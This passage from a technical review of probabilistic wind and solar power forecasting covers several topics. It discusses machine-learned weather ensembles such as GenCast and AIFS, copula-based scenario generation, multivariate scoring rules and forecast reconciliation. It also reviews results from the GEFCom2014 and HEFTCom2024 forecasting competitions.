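The last step adjusts the averaged probabilities with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. If both are 1, nothing changes. If both are 2, the forecast distribution becomes narrower and the 4% falls to 0.5%. If both are 0.5, it becomes wider and the 4% rises to 13%. For each lead time, Dantas and Browell chose λ₀, λ₁, a and b to minimise the CRPS on data they hadn't used to fit the trees.

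Their data covered 34 onshore and 39 offshore farms from 2019 to 2023, with half-hourly metered output. They tested on 2021, 2022 and 2023 in turn, fitting only on earlier years. They removed periods in which the grid operator had instructed a farm to change its output, and they assumed that each farm's available capacity was known in advance, which makes the task easier than it is in practice.

The spread among the 50 members' median outputs measured weather uncertainty, and the width of the range around each median measured weather-to-power uncertainty. Weather-to-power uncertainty stayed roughly constant with lead time and was usually the larger of the two for the first 48 hours. Weather uncertainty grew with lead time and typically became larger two to three days ahead. This change came earlier offshore, probably because there are no hills to make the wind at a farm differ from the wind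 for its grid cell.

The scores crossed over somewhat later. One reference method fed ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast into boosted trees. Another ran the ensemble through a weather-to-power model and corrected the result with EMOS. The ensemble method had the better CRPS from about four days ahead onshore and three days offshore, though at some offshore farms it was better at every lead time. The single-forecast method stayed competitive for so long because Dantas and Browell fitted it separately for each lead time, so it accounted for the average growth in weather errors. It lacked only information about whether the weather on a particular day was easier or harder to predict than usual.

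With weather inputs limited to the same variables and time steps, the combined method matched the single-forecast method on the first day and did better from two days ahead. It also needed only 3 tree models for each farm, while the single-forecast method needed 513. But with its full inputs, the single-forecast method did better for lead times up to a day. The high-resolution forecast was hourly, on a grid of about 10 km, and included wind at 100 m, while the archived ensemble was six-hourly, on a grid of about 50 km, and had wind only at 10 m. This comparison therefore can't show how much a full-resolution ensemble would add to a day-ahead forecast.

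Averages also understate what the ensemble adds. When the members disagreed most, the combined method had the better CRPS at all lead times, including the first day, with comparable inputs. In one example from December 2021, the members disagreed about the wind at an offshore farm only 30 hours ahead, while the single forecast gave no sign of this uncertainty. An operator might buy extra reserve on such days.

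### Ensembles from neural networks

A machine-learned weather model takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts the state 6 or 12 hours later. It then uses that prediction as the next input and repeats until it reaches 15 days. Most developers train on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis of the weather since 1940, which has a grid of about 31 km.

Early models, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, were trained to minimise squared error, so their forecasts average the different ways the weather could turn out. This averaging is particularly harmful for wind. Suppose the wind will blow at 10 m/s, with an equal chance of coming from the west or the north. The average of the two wind vectors has a speed of only 7.1 m/s. On the simplified power curve, the forecast output of the 100 MW farm would be 20 MW, but its actual output would be 58 MW.

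GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, was the first machine-learned ensemble to beat ECMWF's on most measures. It is a diffusion model trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018 (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *GenCast*, 2023). Like the Belgian diffusion model, it starts from pure noise. Guided by the two previous weather states, it refines the noise in steps into a plausible state 12 hours later. Repeating this 30 times gives one 15-day forecast, and using different noise gives another ensemble member. On 2019 data, GenCast's CRPS was significantly better than that of ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time.

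Diffusion is slow because every step forward in time takes many runs of the network. ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) avoids this by training on the CRPS itself. The network receives random noise as an extra input, so the same starting state gives several different forecasts. For such a group of members,

CRPS = average distance from the members to the outcome − ½ × average distance between members.

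The subtracted part rewards differences between members, so a set of identical blurred averages no longer gets the best score. When the group is small, though, training can still push the members too close together. Suppose two members forecast 8 and 11 m/s and the actual wind is 9 m/s. The first average is 1.5. The second is also 1.5 if it counts each member's zero distance from itself, and subtracting half of it gives a score of 0.75. Two members that both forecast 9.5 m/s would get a better score of 0.5. Leaving out the zero distances, which gives the "fair" CRPS, lowers the first pair's score to 0.

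But the fair version is flawed too, since a pair at 9 and 30 m/s would also score 0. ECMWF therefore uses an "almost fair" CRPS, which mixes in a little of the ordinary CRPS. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) reports that the resulting model doesn't smooth its forecasts and beats the 9 km physical ensemble on most variables, near the surface and higher up. A 15-day forecast for one member takes about four minutes on a single graphics processor.

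ECMWF reports in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that CRPS training gave more accurate forecasts than diffusion in its tests, and that NVIDIA and Google DeepMind have since adopted CRPS training, with DeepMind using it for its Functional Generative Networks.

### GenCast's wind power experiment

Price and colleagues also tested GenCast on a simplified version of wind power. They took the forecast wind speed at 10 m for 5,344 wind farms around the world, converted it to output with one idealised power curve, and multiplied by each farm's capacity. They then added up the output of farms within circles of 120, 240 and 480 km, since grid operators mostly need regional totals, and compared GenCast's 50 ensemble members with 50 from ECMWF.

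| Lead time | Improvement in CRPS over ECMWF's ensemble |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 days | About 20% |
| 2 to 4 days | 10 to 20% |
| Up to 10 days | Smaller but statistically significant |

GenCast's gain is large for this field. At the Hungarian solar plants, for example, the best correction method beat the simplest by only 4%. GenCast's gain also held for regional totals, which depend on how the errors at different farms are related.

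However, the experiment used no measured wind farm output. Price and colleagues calculated the "actual" output by applying the same power curve to analysed weather. They used ERA5 to evaluate GenCast, and the starting states of ECMWF's high-resolution forecast to evaluate ECMWF's ensemble. The 10 m wind is also a poor stand-in for wind at hub height. By a common rule of thumb, 6.5 m/s at 10 m corresponds to about 9 m/s at 100 m. A hub-height power curve gives the 100 MW farm 42 MW at the higher speed and 16 MW at the lower one, so the experiment may have put many farms on the wrong part of the curve.

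The opponent has improved since then as well, because ECMWF's ensemble now has a grid twice as fine as in 2019.

### From better weather scores to better power forecasts

GenCast's 20% is an improvement over raw ensembles, which few forecasters would use uncorrected. Kocsis and Baran compared the physical and AIFS ensembles after correction, using wind measured at 9,246 weather stations from July to November 2025. The forecasts ran from one to fifteen days ahead.

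The raw physical ensemble was substantially better at every lead time. After EMOS or quantile regression, the gap was much smaller and statistically significant mostly at short lead times, where the physical ensemble was still better. Part of the difference between two raw ensembles is therefore bias and wrong spread, which forecasters correct anyway. If the same is true of GenCast, its gain in a working power forecast would be well below 20%.

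This result doesn't strictly contradict *AIFS-CRPS*, which claimed a lead on most variables but not all. It does show how much the ranking can depend on whether forecasts are judged against analyses or instrument measurements. GenCast's biggest gains against analyses came in the first two days, the same period in which AIFS did worst against instruments. The comparison is loose because these are different models, but the period matters because day-ahead markets and most reserve decisions fall within it.

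**Coarse grids.** A 31 km cell covers about twelve times the area of a 9 km cell, which probably explains much of the physical ensemble's lead at individual stations. Kocsis and Baran took the nearest grid point in both cases. In the British test, which used metered power, removing the high-resolution forecast's hourly steps and 100 m wind eliminated most of its advantage at the offshore farms and at some of the onshore ones, even though the underlying weather forecast was the same. Two forecasts with equal weather scores can therefore differ in value to a wind farm. Coarse grids should affect regional totals less, since local errors partly cancel.

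Long time steps cause a similar loss. If output jumps from 10 to 70 MW at 13:00 and the model only provides values for 12:00 and 18:00, linear interpolation gives 40 MW at 15:00 instead of 70 MW. Likewise, a six-hour total of sunlight doesn't show whether the clouds came early or late in that period.

When a model is trained on the ERA5 reanalysis, started from it and scored against it, copying ERA5's errors improves its score. Suppose ERA5 gives 7.2 m/s at a hilltop wind farm where the wind is really 9 m/s. A model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would get a perfect weather score, but its winds would lead to a power forecast of 22 MW instead of 42 MW. A weather-to-power model fitted to past output can correct a constant error like this one, but not an error that varies with the weather in ways its inputs don't show.

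ERA5 is also unavailable in real time. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) therefore separates versions of GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather that start from ERA5 from versions that start from ECMWF's live analysis. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) does the same. Price and colleagues started GenCast at 06:00 and 18:00 UTC because ERA5's states at those times use observations from only up to three hours later, compared with up to nine hours at midnight and noon. That left ECMWF's ensemble with a slight advantage in look-ahead. They also warn that, at short lead times, scoring against a single analysis favours ensembles that are too narrow, because the score ignores errors in the analysis.

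Smoothing is the problem closest to being solved. GenCast and AIFS-CRPS both produce members with realistic detail, at least to the extent their grids allow. Models trained on squared error, including the single-forecast version of AIFS, still produce overly smooth forecasts.

Machine-learned forecasts may still be useful for power. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) found that post-processing works on them too, for weather variables. Combining weather forecasts helped in Belgium, and a machine-learned model whose errors differ from the physical model's is a good candidate for such a mix, even if it isn't the best model on its own. A later section describes a team in a live forecasting competition that used a weather model it had trained itself.

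Forecasts that use little energy could matter most in the tails, because they make larger ensembles practical. Kocsis and Baran put the energy use of AIFS at about a thousandth of the physical model's. In a 50-member ensemble, on average only one or two members lie above the 97.5% quantile that California uses for reserve, compared with 25 in a 1,000-member ensemble. The extra members would help only if the ensemble is calibrated that far into the tail. The AIFS ensemble still has 51 members, like the physical one.

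### Models in routine operation

Wind forecasters need wind at about 100 m, and solar forecasters need the sunlight reaching the ground. GenCast provided only the 10 m wind, but its successors provide more variables.

| Model | Status | Grid | Time step | Relevant output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's IFS (physics) | Routine | 9 km | 1 hour up to 90 hours ahead, then 3 and 6 hours | Wind at 10 and 100 m, sunlight |
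| ECMWF's AIFS | Routine since 2025 | About 31 km | 6 hours | Wind at 100 m and sunlight, since version 1.0 of the single forecast |
| Google's WeatherNext 3 | Released September 2026 | About 11 km for surface variables | 1 hour | Sunlight and cloud cover |
| GenCast | Research model | About 28 km | 12 hours | Wind at 10 m |

ECMWF made the single-forecast AIFS operational on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), and the ensemble followed on 1 July. Both run four times a day alongside the physical model. Slides from GEWEX (2026), an international research programme on water and energy, list 100 m wind, surface sunlight and cloud cover among the additions in AIFS 1.0.

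ECMWF scheduled version 2 of both AIFS models for 12 May 2026 (*50r1 AIFSv2 data seminar*, 2026). The upgrade adds waves, more land-surface variables and more stratospheric levels (Clare, Hahner and colleagues, *Implementation of AIFS v2*). Wave forecasts may help maintenance crews plan trips to offshore turbines. But the model grid and six-hour step stay the same, which limits what AIFS alone can offer a day-ahead solar forecast.

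WeatherNext 3 removes both limits. Its abstract describes hourly output, a 0.1° grid for surface variables, and a new forecast every hour from the latest satellite images. It also notes that models trained only on analyses inherit the biases of those analyses. To reduce this problem, the developers trained temperature and humidity forecasts against weather stations. The abstract mentions no such training for wind or sunlight, where power forecasters would want it most. Google offers the model through its cloud service (*Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model*, 2026).

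*Two-Stage Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) describes physical models as still the operational standard for solar power forecasts a few hours to a day ahead. It splits solar forecast errors much as Dantas and Browell split wind errors, measuring the weather error by comparing forecast sunlight with satellite estimates and treating the plant's own behaviour separately.

When a weather model is updated often, forecasters have few past forecasts from the current version to fit to. If the model needs little computing time, they can partly solve this by rerunning it for past dates themselves. At four minutes a member, a year of daily 50-member forecasts would take one graphics processor about 51 days. The rerun dates have to be later than the model's training data. ECMWF trained AIFS Single 1.0 on reanalysis and live analyses up to 2022, so a rerun for 2020 would cover dates the model was trained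 on, and a weather-to-power model fitted to those forecasts would give intervals that are too narrow.

### Forecasts made directly from observations

Machine-learned models still depend on the physical system for their starting states. GenCast used perturbed states from a physical ensemble, and version 2 of the AIFS ensemble starts from the IFS control analysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes AI-DOP (direct observation prediction), a model without this dependence that ECMWF is now testing.

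A normal analysis combines observations with a recent short-range forecast, which takes a lot of computation. AI-DOP uses neither an analysis nor a reanalysis. ECMWF trained a version of AIFS only on gridded observations from satellites, weather stations, ships, buoys, balloons and aircraft. The model processes the last 30 hours of observations in five six-hour windows, builds an internal representation of the atmosphere, and makes its forecast from that.

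Since 2025 ECMWF has connected this model to its live stream of observations, which it processes every ten minutes. Two versions run daily, on grids of about 100 km and 30 km. Forecasts can be ready within minutes of the latest observations, and ECMWF sees no basic obstacle to hourly or half-hourly updates.

For power forecasting, the speed is the main attraction, because old observations make ordinary weather models less accurate over the next few hours. A forecast based on observations only minutes old could narrow the gap to statistical models that use live output, particularly when a front is approaching that a farm's own meter can't yet detect.

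But AI-DOP is a prototype that uses only some of the available observations, and its grids are at least three times as coarse as the physical model's. The observations also provide little information about wind at turbine height. Ground stations usually measure wind at 10 m, satellite instruments infer it at the sea surface or at cloud height, and only balloons and aircraft near airports regularly sample the air around 100 m. Wind farms continuously measure wind at hub height, but ECMWF doesn't list their data among the inputs.

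## Tests on past data: forecasts that are consistent across hours and places

The methods described so far give each wind farm or solar plant a separate distribution for each hour. Many of an operator's questions involve several hours or places at once, such as how fast solar output will fall in the evening, how much energy a battery should hold, or how much the whole fleet will produce. An operator can't answer these questions from separate distributions, even if each one is perfectly calibrated.

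### Why quantiles don't add up

Suppose the forecast errors at two wind farms are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 MW. The 90% quantile of the shortfall is then 128 MW at each farm. Adding the two gives 256 MW, but the 90% quantile of the total shortfall is only 181 MW, for the same reason as with the wind and demand errors in the reserve example. For errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ,

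standard deviation of the total = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂).

With ρ = 0 this is 141 MW, and 1.28 × 141 MW is about 181 MW. The answer depends on ρ, which the separate forecasts don't include.

| Correlation between the errors | 90% quantile of the total | Standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 181 MW | 141 MW |
| 0.5 | 222 MW | 100 MW |
| 0.9 | 250 MW | 45 MW |
| 1 | 256 MW | 0 MW |

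The same numbers apply to two consecutive hours at one farm. The total is then the energy a battery needs to cover both hours, and the difference is the error in the forecast ramp. A higher correlation calls for a bigger battery but makes the ramp easier to predict. The hourly quantiles are the same in all four rows.

Small correlations matter more as the number of sites grows. If the forecast errors at 100 sites each have a standard deviation of 1 MW, the standard deviation of the total error is 10 MW when the errors are independent and 46 MW when every pair of sites has a correlation of 0.2. In the second case, an operator who assumed independence would get a range for the total less than a quarter of the right width.

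### Correlated scenarios from a Gaussian copula

A copula is the part of a joint distribution that describes how the variables depend on each other. Sklar's theorem says that any joint distribution can be split into a copula and the separate distributions. A forecaster can therefore keep the calibrated hourly distributions and add the dependence afterwards. The Gaussian copula borrows the dependence from a multivariate normal distribution:

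1. For each past hour and site, calculate the PIT value from the section on scoring, such as 0.1 for an output of 20 MW on the 100 MW farm's example evening.
2. Convert it to a normal score, the point below which a standard normal variable falls with that probability. For 0.1 the score is −1.28, and for 0.5 it is 0.
3. Calculate the correlations between the scores at different sites and hours.
4. Draw random sets of normal scores that have these correlations.
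5. Convert each score back to megawatts with tomorrow's distributions. A score of −1.28 at 18:00 becomes 20 MW.

Each set of scores becomes one scenario. The hourly distributions do not change, because the scores for any single hour still follow a standard normal distribution. If the scores at 18:00 and 19:00 have a correlation of 0.9, a scenario at the 10% quantile of the 18:00 forecast will lie between the 6% and 24% quantiles of the 19:00 forecast about two-thirds of the time.

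The forecaster can now also calculate the chance that the farm's output stays below its 10% quantile for six hours in a row. With hourly quantiles alone, the forecaster could only place that chance between one in a million and one in ten. The copula gives about 4% if every pair of hours has a correlation of 0.9, and about 0.4% if the correlation is 0.5.

Estimating the correlations is the hard part. *Weather-Informed Probabilistic Forecasting and Scenario Generation in Power Systems* (2024) uses a single copula for all sites and all hours of the forecast. With 1,000 sites and 24 hours, that means 24,000 variables and about 288 million pairs, far too many to estimate reliably from a few years of daily forecasts. A common shortcut is to calculate the correlations from a formula instead. For solar power at a single location, *Multi-Period Flexibility Forecast for Low Voltage Prosumers* (2017)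 assumes that the correlation between two hours falls exponentially with the gap between them. If the formula is exp(−gap ÷ 10 hours), the correlation is 0.90 for neighbouring hours and 0.55 for hours six apart.

A Gaussian copula also weakens the link between sites in the extremes. With a correlation of 0.5, when one site is below its 10% quantile, the other is below its own 32% of the time, but for the 1% quantile this falls to 13%. Real wind lulls can cover a whole region, so a Gaussian copula may understate the risk that matters most for reserve. *Wind Energy* mentions more refined copulas as an option, though they add complexity.

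### From 1,149 solar sites to a fleet total

Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues (2026), in *CoCopula*, measured how much the dependence between sites matters, using the American solar forecasts used earlier with the context-aware conformal method. They estimated the correlations between sites from at least six months of data, drew 1,000 scenarios for each hour, added up the sites' output in each scenario and tested the totals on July to December. They then recalibrated the totals with the context-aware method. The table shows how often the 90% intervals for each grid's total contained the actual value.

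| Grid | Sites assumed independent | Gaussian copula | Copula, then recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwest | 12.7% | 65.5% | 94.0% |
| Texas | 14.5% | 60.9% | 92.8% |
| Central plains | 25.7% | 59.6% | 93.7% |

Assuming independence made the intervals nearly useless. The copula fixed much of the problem, but the site forecasts were too narrow, especially around sunrise and sunset, so their total was too narrow as well. After recalibration, the interval scores were within 8% of those of a forecast made directly for the whole grid and recalibrated the same way. An operator that buys forecasts site by site can therefore do about as well as one with a whole-grid forecast.

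The recalibration has the timing problem described earlier, because it used output from all 24 hours of the previous day. It also adjusts only the interval for the total, so the site scenarios no longer match the adjusted interval.

### Borrowing the weather ensemble's pattern

Each member of a weather ensemble is a complete forecast in which the same front crosses one farm after another, so the ensemble already contains dependence across hours and places. Correcting each hour and site separately loses this pattern. *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (2013) introduced ensemble copula coupling, which restores the pattern by reordering the corrected values. For each hour and site, the forecaster takes as many evenly spaced quantiles from the corrected distribution as there are members, then gives the highest value to the member with the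 highest raw forecast, the second highest to the member with the second highest, and so on.

In an example with three members, the corrected values are the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, which are 29, 42 and 59 MW at 18:00 and 35, 55 and 80 MW at 19:00.

| Member | Raw forecast, 18:00 and 19:00 | After coupling |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 and 60 MW | 59 and 55 MW |
| B | 40 and 35 MW | 29 and 35 MW |
| C | 45 and 70 MW | 42 and 80 MW |

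Member C still has the steep rise, and B is still the calm scenario. But only the members' order is preserved, so A's small rise has become a small fall.

The method needs no correlation matrix, and its pattern changes with the day's weather, but it also reproduces the ensemble's faults. For example, if two farms use wind forecasts from the same grid cell, each ensemble member has the same rank at both, and the scenarios treat the farms' errors as perfectly dependent. An older method, the Schaake shuffle, takes the order from past observations instead. This gives realistic local patterns, but in the standard version they do not depend on today's weather. According to *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2022), comparisons have often found that the two methods perform similarly.

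### Two scores for whole scenarios

The energy score extends the CRPS to many hours or places at once, with the same formula as for an ensemble's CRPS:

energy score = average distance from the scenarios to the outcome − ½ × average distance between scenarios.

The distance in the energy score is the square root of the summed squared differences over all hours and places. The score is strictly proper, but it changes little when a forecast gets the dependence between hours or places wrong. For example, if the errors in two hours each have a standard deviation of 100 MW and their correlation is 0.9, the true distribution has an expected energy score of 82.7 MW. A forecast with the right distribution for each hour that treats the hours as independent scores 86.3 MW, only 4% worse, although its standard deviation for the ramp between them is about three times the true value.

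The variogram score compares differences between pairs of hours or places:

variogram score = sum over all pairs of (actual difference − average difference in the scenarios)².

The score uses the absolute differences, which the forecaster may raise to a power such as 0.5. Without this power, the independent forecast in the example scores about nine times worse than the true one.

The variogram score doesn't measure the level of output. If a forecaster adds 50 MW to every hour of every scenario, the score doesn't change, which is why *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) classes it as proper but not strictly proper. The score also doesn't distinguish rises from falls, so a forecast of a 60 MW rise gets a perfect score if output falls by 60 MW.

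*Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) tested multivariate scores on financial data. The energy score was generally worse at distinguishing between models, and the variogram score with a power of 0.5 picked the wrong model least often. The paper recommends using several scores together.

### A test at 129 German weather stations

*Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (Lakatos, 2026) compared the reordering methods on two-day-ahead forecasts of 10 m wind speed from April to December 2016. Correcting each station separately with EMOS improved the CRPS by 13% and the energy score by 4%, but it made the variogram score worse. Of the established methods, a Schaake shuffle that picks past days whose observations fit the day's corrected forecasts did best, beating both ensemble copula coupling and the Gaussian copula.

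Lakatos also proposed a method that starts from the order of past observations, tries 50,000 random swaps and keeps those that lower a mix of the two scores. Its variants beat the best established method by 1.1 to 1.7% on the energy score and 5.5 to 8.0% on the variogram score.

A check in the appendix suggests that the established methods perform poorly. Lakatos shuffled the corrected values at random at each station, which amounts to assuming independent errors. The new method beat this random order by 1.1% and 7.6%, about the same margins as over the best established method, so that method did roughly as well as random shuffling. The separately corrected forecast probably scored so badly because its values stayed in ascending order at every station, which made one member the windiest everywhere and so implied perfect dependence between stations.

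This doesn't contradict the solar result, because neither score evaluates forecasts of the total, where the effects of small correlations across many sites add up. An operator who needs the total should score forecasts of it as well.

### Making site, region and national forecasts agree

Operators often have one forecast for each farm and another for the region, from different models. Reconciliation adjusts the forecasts so that those for the farms add up to the one for the region. Suppose a region's two farms have forecasts of 40 and 60 MW, and the regional forecast is 110 MW. The bottom-up method ignores the regional forecast and uses the farms' total of 100 MW. The top-down method ignores that total and splits the regional 110 MW between the farms, for example into 44 and 66 MW.

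The minimum-trace method instead moves each forecast according to how unreliable it is. If the errors are independent, with variances of 100 and 400 for the farms and 500 for the region, the farms absorb 10% and 40% of the 10 MW gap and the region absorbs 50%. The reconciled forecasts are 41, 64 and 105 MW. They are also more accurate, because the region now combines two independent estimates of the same quantity, and its error variance falls from 500 to 250. In general,

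reconciled forecasts = S (SᵀW⁻¹S)⁻¹ SᵀW⁻¹ × original forecasts,

where the matrix S adds up farms into regions and W holds the variances and covariances of the original errors. Rønlev-Knudsen, Madsen and Møller (2026), in *Online forecast reconciliation using linear models*, show how to update the weights as new data arrive, though their test case is district heating. The same method can make hourly forecasts agree with daily ones.

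For probabilistic forecasts, the forecaster can apply the adjustment to each scenario. Wen and Pinson (2025), in *Pooling Probabilistic Forecasts for Cooperative Wind Power Offering*, tried this on eight wind farms in northern New York, fitting on the first 80% of 2018 and testing on the rest. They compared a linear adjustment with a neural network, training both on the energy score. They also simulated selling the farms' output jointly at fixed prices, with deficits costing three times as much as surpluses. Under the bidding rule from the earlier section, the best amount to sell is the 25% quantile of total output.

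| Method | Energy score (MW) | Profit of all eight farms ($ per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| No reconciliation, each farm sells alone | 265 | 11,624 |
| Bottom-up | 415 | 11,723 |
| Linear reconciliation | 207 | 12,072 |
| Neural network | 156 | 12,182 |

The bottom-up method had the worst score because the farm forecasts were poorer than the regional one. It still earned slightly more than selling each farm's output separately, since errors at different farms partly cancel. The neural network's energy score was 24% better than the linear method's, but its profit was only 0.9% higher. The gain was small because most of the profit is the day-ahead value of the wind, which no forecast can change, and because the amount sold depends on just one quantile of the total output. The output data were simulated, the test covered about ten weeks, and even the neural network's scenarios were too narrow.

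### Revising the rest of the day

A day-ahead forecast becomes outdated as the day's actual output comes in. *Nearest Neighbor Functional Curve Completion for Intraday Probabilistic Revisions* (Terrén-Serrano and Ludkovski, October 2026) presents a way to revise the whole remaining curve. At noon, for example, the method searches a database for past days with similar output so far, a similar day-ahead forecast and a similar season. It keeps the 150 closest in distance to the site and uses the afternoons of those days as scenarios. It usually blends each scenario gradually with that day's own day-ahead forecast.

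The test used simulated output from Texas wind sites, with 2017 as the database and 2018 as the test year. The table gives the RMSE over the rest of the day, as a percentage of capacity. The two comparison forecasts are the day-ahead forecast adjusted to the latest output and ARIMA, a standard time-series model.

| Time of update | New method (median) | Re-anchored day-ahead forecast | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
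| 06:00 | 13.2 | 14.3 | 24.9 |
| 12:00 | 14.4 | 14.8 | 21.7 |
| 18:00 | 14.0 | 15.9 | 20.6 |

The gain over re-anchoring was only 3% at noon but 12% at 18:00. These figures are probably too high, because Terrén-Serrano and Ludkovski used the test year's output to remove bias from the day-ahead forecasts. They also tuned the settings on other Texas sites in the same year, so the tuning and test data covered the same weather.

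Terrén-Serrano and Ludkovski found that 90% bands built separately for each moment contained about 90% of individual outcomes, but the whole remaining curve on only 28 to 51% of occasions. They therefore also built bands from whole scenarios, ranking the 150 curves by how central they are over the full period and enclosing the most central ones. These bands contained the whole curve 74 to 88% of the time, but their interval score was 4 to 7% worse. In a further test on real output from five Texas wind regions in 2025, the bands built separately for each moment again failed to contain most whole curves.

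Later sections describe how operators use scenarios, such as New England's set of 1,000 and the few that Britain selects, and how much they save in simulated unit commitment.

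## Forecasting competitions: accuracy and revenue under live conditions

Researchers who run a backtest choose their own data, reference forecast and score, whereas the organiser of a forecasting competition makes those choices and scores every entrant on the same hours. Browell, van der Meer and colleagues (2025), in *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024*, point out that academics and companies continuously report better forecasts, but that differences in data and scoring make their methods hard to compare.

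A live competition also rules out leakage, because entrants forecast days that haven't happened yet. They have to cope with late weather data, broken equipment and their own mistakes, which backtests usually leave out.

### The 2014 competition

The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 had separate tracks for electricity demand, prices, wind power and solar power, and required probabilistic forecasts in all four. It attracted 581 participants from 61 countries, according to Hong, Pinson and colleagues (2016) in *Probabilistic energy forecasting*. Hong (2014) announced a plan to run it for 15 weeks, with the organisers releasing more data each week so that entrants could update their forecasts.

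Entrants submitted 99 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, and the organisers averaged the pinball loss over them, as *Probabilistic energy forecasting through quantile regression in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2024) describes. The final ranking used each team's percentage improvement over a benchmark, weighted by task number, so the tenth task counted ten times as much as the first. This rewarded teams that improved during the competition.

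Teams using boosted trees won both the wind and the solar track. For the wind track, Landry, Erlinger and colleagues (2016, *Probabilistic gradient boosting machines for GEFCom2014 wind forecasting*) fitted separate trees for each wind zone and quantile, then added a second layer of models that used information from correlated farms. For the solar track, which covered three solar farms hour by hour, Huang and Perry (2016, *A semi-empirical approach using gradient boosting and k-nearest neighbors regression*) combined boosted trees with a search for similar past cases. Nagy, Barta and colleagues (2016) came second in both tracks by combining two tree-based models. They had to correct the combined probabilities so that these always rose with output.

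Researchers still use the 2014 data to test new methods. *Creating Probabilistic Forecasts from Arbitrary Deterministic Forecasts using Conditional Invertible Neural Networks* (2023) reports that even a linear regression, once converted into a probabilistic forecast, would have finished in the top five of the price track. The results aren't really comparable, though, because the original entrants had to submit before they knew the outcomes, while researchers working nine years later could try many versions of a method on public data.

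In a smaller competition in 2020, entrants submitted day-ahead quantile forecasts of wind power for Sweden's four price regions. *Quantile combination for the EEM20 wind power forecasting competition* (Browell et al., 2020) describes the second-place entry, a weighted mix of a tree-based model and a smooth statistical one. The mix outperformed both models in all four regions.

### A live competition with one British portfolio

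The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024 (HEFTCom2024) covered Hornsea 1, a 1.2 GW offshore wind farm, and all the solar panels in the east of England, about 2.4 GW. A working group of the engineering association IEEE organised it, and the wind farm developer Ørsted paid for the prizes.

Entrants had to submit by 09:20 UTC every day from 19 February to 18 May 2024. For each half-hour of the next day, they sent nine quantiles of the portfolio's total output, from 10% to 90%, and the amount of energy they wanted to sell in the day-ahead auction. The organisers supplied three years of past forecasts from a German and an American weather model, along with live updates four times a day. Entrants could also use any other data.

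More than 170 teams registered, 66 submitted at least once, and 24 finished. Most dropouts left after a poor start. Teams could miss up to five days, which the organisers filled with a simple benchmark forecast. Nearly all the entrants worked or studied in the energy sector, so the results, especially those of the finishers, reflect what capable specialists can do.

The winning team, SVK, had an average pinball loss of 22.18 MWh per half-hour, and the runner-up, UI BUD, had 23.18 MWh. The portfolio could produce at most about 1,800 MWh in a half-hour. Doubling the winner's score and allowing for the missing tails gives a CRPS of roughly 40 MWh, or a little over 2% of capacity.

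| Team | Pinball loss, all hours (MWh) | 8 am to 8 pm | Overnight | Revenue (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVK | 22.18 | 30.88 | 13.48 | 88.88 |
| UI BUD | 23.18 | 30.60 | 15.74 | 88.07 |
| Rnt | 24.64 | 31.93 | 17.35 | 88.29 |
| GEB | 25.16 | 33.32 | 16.99 | 88.18 |
| BridgeForCast | 25.34 | 33.30 | 17.38 | 87.67 |
| Organisers' stronger reference | 25.38 | 35.88 | 14.86 | 87.96 |
| Organisers' benchmark | 53.58 | | | 82.23 |

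### A broken cable and 37 hours of negative prices

On 19 January, a fault on Hornsea 1's export cable limited how much power the farm could send ashore. European market rules required the farm's owner to report the fault publicly, but neither the organisers nor the entrants were following those notices. The organisers started the competition on 1 February, then noticed the problem and restarted the competition on 20 February. By the end of the competition, the market had received 64 notices about the farm's export limit.

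The training data contained no comparable cable limit, so a model fitted to it would still forecast up to 1,200 MW on a windy night, even when the cable could carry less. The simplest fix is to cap every wind quantile at the current limit. Team GEB (Pu, Fan and colleagues, 2025, *A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024*) noticed that the farm's highest output usually fell short of the reported limit, so they capped each quantile at between 90% and 100% of it and retuned the percentages as results came in.

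Teams with one model for total output found the fault harder to handle, because they had no separate wind forecast to cap. The organisers' benchmark ignored the fault, which explains its very poor score. Several teams, including UI BUD, forecast too much power throughout, especially at night, when all the output is wind. UI BUD had the best daytime score of any team and lost first place solely because of its overnight forecasts.

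Negative wholesale prices caused a different kind of error. On 23 March, they led Hornsea 1 to stop generating for seven hours, which none of the entrants predicted. The same thing happened on three days in April. Negative prices affected 37 hours in all, less than 2% of the competition, and no team reported a method for dealing with them.

Such hours can still affect an average score. Suppose a team forecasts about 300 MWh for a half-hour, with a narrow range, and output falls to zero. The average pinball loss for that half-hour is about 150 MWh. If this happened in all 37 hours, it would add 2.6 MWh to the team's score for the whole competition, more than the gap between first and third place. The weather forecast may have been perfect in those hours, but the team also needed a price forecast.

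### How the leading teams made their forecasts

SVK built its forecast in two stages. The first used CatBoost, a program for boosted trees, to train separate wind and solar models for each of three weather forecasts. Each model predicted all nine quantiles from the weather at many grid points, the weather in the hours before and after, and the calendar. The team tuned the number of trees and left every other setting at its default. In the second stage, a linear quantile regression for each of the nine levels combined the 27 quantiles from the three wind models or the three solar models.

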